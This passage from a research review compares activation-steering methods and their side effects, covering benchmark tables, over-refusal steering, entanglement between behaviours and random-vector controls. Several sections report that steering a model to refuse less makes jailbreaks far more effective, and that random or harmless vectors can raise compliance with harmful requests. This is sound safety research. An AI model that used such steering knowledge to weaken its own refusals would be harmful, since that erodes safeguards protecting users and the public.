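For individual kinds of direction, their most detailed published numbers come from a test on 50 text concepts. The table shows the changes from the unsteered model on English prompts. All three ratings run from 0 to 2, and each method has one strength for all concepts:

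| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: fluency lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Probe | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Feature that best detects the concept | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
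| Difference of means, shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The difference of means gained much more of the concept than the probe or the features, so its larger losses don't show that it is more harmful. Some of the other rows have gains close enough to compare their losses. In the 2B model, the probe and the feature chosen for detection both gained 0.11, but the feature lost more relevance and fluency. In the 9B model, the probe gained slightly more than the feature with the matching label and lost half as much relevance. Probes and features that add similar amounts of a concept may therefore still differ in their side effects, though the gaps are small and the table has no error bars.

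The side effects also vary with the language of the prompt. In the 2B model, concept gains on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts were about the same as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.12 to 0.41 for the probe and from 0.15 to 0.31 for the feature with the matching label. The probe therefore looks less damaging than the feature in English but more damaging in the other languages.

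Two directions with the same average across the eleven measures can still have quite different effects on individual measures, because a loss in knowledge and an equal gain in truthfulness cancel out. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each measure, the rankings disagreed, especially in the 2B model. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

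At low strength, some vectors slightly improved the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU. Reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, which suggests that the effect depends on the direction rather than on any small disturbance. Feature steering can also reduce capabilities outside these two benchmarks. Raj cites 2026 work by Sprejer and colleagues on the trade-off between behavior and capability in feature steering as part of the evidence that steering can lower task accuracy and output quality.

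### Whom the choice of concepts favors

The concepts in both benchmarks come from the labels of features in the Gemma Scope SAEs. This seems to favor the dictionary method, because every one of these concepts is guaranteed to have its own feature, whereas refusal and honesty might not have one.

But the choice also puts the features at a disadvantage. The supervised methods learn from text written to fit the label, and the judge grades replies against the same label. If the label misdescribes the feature, a difference of means still learns the labeled concept, but the feature's effect stays the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow labels explain at least part of the features' poor results. Poor labels can't be the whole explanation, because choosing features by labeled examples instead didn't improve steering in either benchmark.

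The ranking of probes and features also changes between benchmarks. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the feature with the matching label scored 0.191 in AxBench and the probe scored 0.108. At the same layer in SteerScope, the probe improved the overall score by 0.212 and the feature by 0.079. Two design differences could explain the reversal. AxBench chose a strength for each concept, whereas SteerScope used one strength per method, which would lower the features' scores if their best strengths vary more across concepts. SteerScope also used pairs of examples that answer the same instruction with and without the concept, which gives the supervised methods a cleaner contrast. The difference of means scored higher than both in each benchmark.

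The task itself also causes some of the lost relevance. The prompt for writing positive examples requires the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so steering with a vector that reproduces those examples well should sometimes produce off-topic text. Refusal, honesty and sycophancy don't have this problem, and most of the benchmark concepts are more like topics than behaviors, so the rankings are a weak guide to how the same methods would compare on those three behaviors.

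### Over-refusal steering and jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, come closer to a direct comparison for refusal. Their aim was to reduce over-refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three things that steering should leave alone:

1. General abilities, such as fluency, knowledge and mathematics.
2. Closely related behavior, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful.
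3. The same related behavior under attack, when a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) precedes the harmful request.

They built each direction by contrasting helpful replies with refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The first two columns count answers to harmless requests, from the training dataset and from a harder one, and the last two use a safety score based on a classifier's rating of the replies:

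| Model and direction | Answered, same dataset | Answered, harder dataset | MMLU | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: difference of means | +9 | +14 | −4 | −3 | −28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: probe | +7 | +12 | −5 | −1 | −27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: difference of means | +11 | +34 | −4 | −2 | −17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: probe | +10 | +38 | −1 | −2 | −15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B: difference of means | +30 | +26 | −5 | −5 | −9 |
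| Llama 3.2 3B: probe | +32 | +24 | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| Gemma 2 2B: difference of means | +18 | +20 | +1 | +4 | −16 |
| Gemma 2 2B: probe | +13 | +15 | −1 | +3 | −18 |

The probe and difference-of-means directions did the intended job about equally well and had nearly the same side effects. In each model, their effects on safety under jailbreaks differed by no more than 2 points. Of the published results, this one comes closest to passing a sameness test for a probe and a difference of means. Testing safety only on plain harmful requests would have missed a large side effect. Safety on those requests barely changed, while in Llama 8B the safety score under jailbreaks fell from 55 to 27 or 28.

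The match is weaker evidence about the model's internals than it might seem. Two optimized directions also lowered safety under jailbreaks, by 27 and 32 points in Llama 8B and by 16 and 22 in Qwen. Goyal and Daumé plotted activations along their two main axes of variation and found that jailbreaks move harmful requests close to harmless ones. Safety probably fell because any change that makes a model more willing to answer requests in that region weakens its defenses, whichever direction or pathway produces it. Goyal and Daumé also chose the layer, token position and strength for each method by the same rule, which rewarded answers to harmless requests and penalized answers to harmful ones. This may have made the methods more alike than they would be at one fixed layer and token position.

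The agreement was weaker with other training examples. A second version added refusals of harmful requests to the positive examples so that the direction would preserve those refusals. In Llama 8B, the probe direction then increased answers on the harder dataset by 32 points and reduced safety on harmful requests by 10 points. The difference of means increased answers by 15 points and reduced safety by 4. An optimized direction lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points in this version and by 3 in the first. Changing the examples can therefore alter a method's side effects more than switching methods does.

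Goyal and Daumé tested a method that computes one difference of means for false refusals and another for true refusals, subtracts from the first its component along the second, and ablates what remains. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points, even though the ablated direction was perpendicular to the true-refusal direction. They left out dictionary features, partly because earlier work had found them unreliable for refusal, so there are no comparable results for those features.

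### How steering one behavior changes others

Over-refusal steering is one case of what *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls entanglement, in which intervening on one safety behavior affects others. The benchmark covers nine safety perspectives, including refusal, hallucination and bias, and measures how steering affects the target behavior and every other behavior it tests.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 67 behaviors, including empathy, analogy use, very short answers and strictness in refusing. The team computed a difference-of-means direction for each behavior in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, using about 50 pairs of prompts per behavior. In each model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the behavior they were built for. The team used the remaining behaviors only as outcomes to measure.

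For each working direction, they found the range of strengths, from subtraction to addition, over which the text stayed intact. They steered at five strengths in that range on 96 prompts, drew four replies per prompt at each strength, and had Gemma 4 31B score every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4. For each behavior, they fitted a straight line to the scores and multiplied its slope by the width of the range to get one entry in a table of cross-effects. If a thoroughness vector raises the average score for admitting uncertainty from 2.0 to 2.3 over its range, that entry is +0.3. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

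Steering one behavior usually changed others too. After correction for the number of tests, 33 percent of the pairs in Gemma 4B and about 50 percent in the other two models showed a statistically significant effect. This amounts to an average of 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior, depending on the model. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma 4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

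Most of this variation follows a single axis, from elaborate replies to terse ones, which accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in each model's table. Reply length explains at most 19 percent, so the axis is not simply an effect of length. The strongest pattern in the scores of unsteered replies accounts for only about 10 percent, so overlap in the scoring rubrics doesn't explain the axis either. Roughly half of the significant effects remain mostly intact when the axis is removed.

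All of these directions are differences of means, so we can't use the study to rank the methods. But it does show a problem with comparing side effects to test whether two directions target the same behavior. If every behavior's profile of side effects were 64 percent elaboration and 36 percent its own, two unrelated behaviors would have profiles with a correlation of 0.64 or −0.64. The size of an effect also depended more on the behavior measured, which alone explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in size, than on the behavior steered, which explained 5 to 15 percent. Two refusal directions could therefore have similar profiles mainly because some behaviors are easy to disturb. A better comparison would first subtract the average profile of many unrelated directions.

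The scores should be treated with some caution. When one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviors without seeing the scores, the ratings agreed with the scores well enough to meet the team's standard for only four behaviors. Scores from a second language model, from another family, did agree closely with those from the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

### Why cosine similarity can't predict these side effects

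The table isn't symmetric. In Gemma 4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty makes it less thorough. In the three models, 18 to 26 percent of the behavior pairs with significant effects both ways had effects with opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs). Further tests of each of these pairs confirmed nearly all of them.

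Cosine similarity can't reproduce such a pair, because the cosine between u and v equals the cosine between v and u. Any prediction based on it alone assigns the same number x to both effects. If the true effects are a and b, the total squared error is

(x − a)² + (x − b)²,

which is smallest at x = (a + b)/2, where it equals (a − b)²/2. For a = 0.3 and b = −0.2, the best prediction is 0.05 both ways and the error is 0.125. Predicting no effect at all gives an error of 0.13, so the best symmetric prediction is hardly an improvement, and it has the wrong sign for one of the two effects. The same argument applies to whitened cosines, distances and any other measure that ignores order.

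The asymmetry arises because the direction that produces a behavior generally isn't the one that later layers read it from. Let vᵢ be the steering direction for behavior i and rᵢ its readout. To first order, steering behavior i changes behavior j by rⱼ·vᵢ, while steering j changes i by rᵢ·vⱼ. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), r₁ = (1, −0.4) and r₂ = (0.3, 1). Each vector raises its own behavior by 1, but v₁ also raises behavior 2 by 0.3, and v₂ lowers behavior 1 by 0.4. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0, so it doesn't predict either side effect.

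Two steering directions must differ if their effects on each other's behavior have opposite signs, because a single vector that steered both behaviors would raise both. Matching signs don't show that the directions are the same, since two different vectors can easily produce them.

Cosine similarity was a poor predictor of side effects, even with the symmetric pairs included. On behaviors left out of the fit, it explained 6 percent of the variance in Gemma 4B, 1 percent in Gemma 12B and 19 percent in Qwen. The best of several variants reached 23 percent. Whitening helped in the Gemma models but not in Qwen, and choosing the right variant requires measuring the side effects first. Raj likewise found that the geometry of seven behavior directions only modestly predicted how steering one behavior would change another.

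The result also undermines the common safety check of comparing a new steering direction with the refusal direction and treating a low cosine as reassuring. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that cosine and the measured change in refusal. The estimates were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and no confidence interval extended above 0.19.

Their own forecast replaces the cosine with the readout formula. They used unsteered text to train a probe for each behavior and a linear map W that predicts later activations from those at the steered layer. The predicted effect of steering with vᵢ on behavior j is rⱼ·(Wvᵢ), which can change if i and j are swapped. The forecast ranked the side effects better than the plain cosine did. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. It was not clearly better at predicting whether a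 large effect would be an increase or a decrease. In the tenth of effects that each method predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time and the cosine 66 to 75 percent, a gap that could be due to chance.

### Harm from random directions and how to control for it

Some side effects can occur even when a direction has no meaning. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that both random vectors and SAE features can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also cite 2026 work by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors for harmless purposes, such as producing JSON, made jailbreaks more successful. If two directions both make a model less safe, that alone is poor evidence that they share a target.

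Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that random directions changed their behavior scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The two findings may be compatible. Ong and colleagues ran only a small check, on mostly harmless prompts, and an average near zero can hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others. Changes can't cancel out this way in a test on harmful requests if the unsteered model refuses all of them, because any change in outcome then makes the model less safe.

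To find out how much of an effect belongs to the direction itself, researchers compare it with vectors that share some of its other properties. Raj used three such controls at the settings already chosen for each behavior:

- A random vector of the same length shows what any push of that size would do. It can be too easy a comparison, because a random vector may fall mostly along axes to which the model hardly responds.
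- A vector built from the real examples with shuffled labels preserves the way activations vary in the data and removes the link to the behavior. The difference between two random halves is usually short, so it has to be rescaled if length is to be ruled out as an explanation.
- A vector matched on off-target change, meaning the disturbance to predictions on unrelated text, rules out the possibility that the real vector works only by being more disruptive.

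The usual measure for the third control is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities of each next token without and with steering. If steering changes the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 60 and 40 percent, the divergence is about 0.02. When steering is weak, the divergence grows with the square of the steering strength. A random vector with a divergence of 0.02 would therefore have to be made about twice as strong to match a steering vector with a divergence of 0.08.

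Raj's differences of means clearly outperformed all three controls on their target behaviors, but side effects need to be compared with the same controls. Suppose two refusal vectors each lower safety under jailbreaks by 15 points. If matched random vectors lower it by 12, only 3 points of the shared drop could reflect a common target.

Random vectors are also unlikely to reproduce the shift between elaborate and terse replies that dominates Ong and colleagues' table. A refusal vector and an honesty vector could both beat all three controls and still share most of their side effects, because both make replies shorter. A real steering vector for an unrelated behavior, such as analogy use, would help separate that shared shift from side effects specific to refusal.
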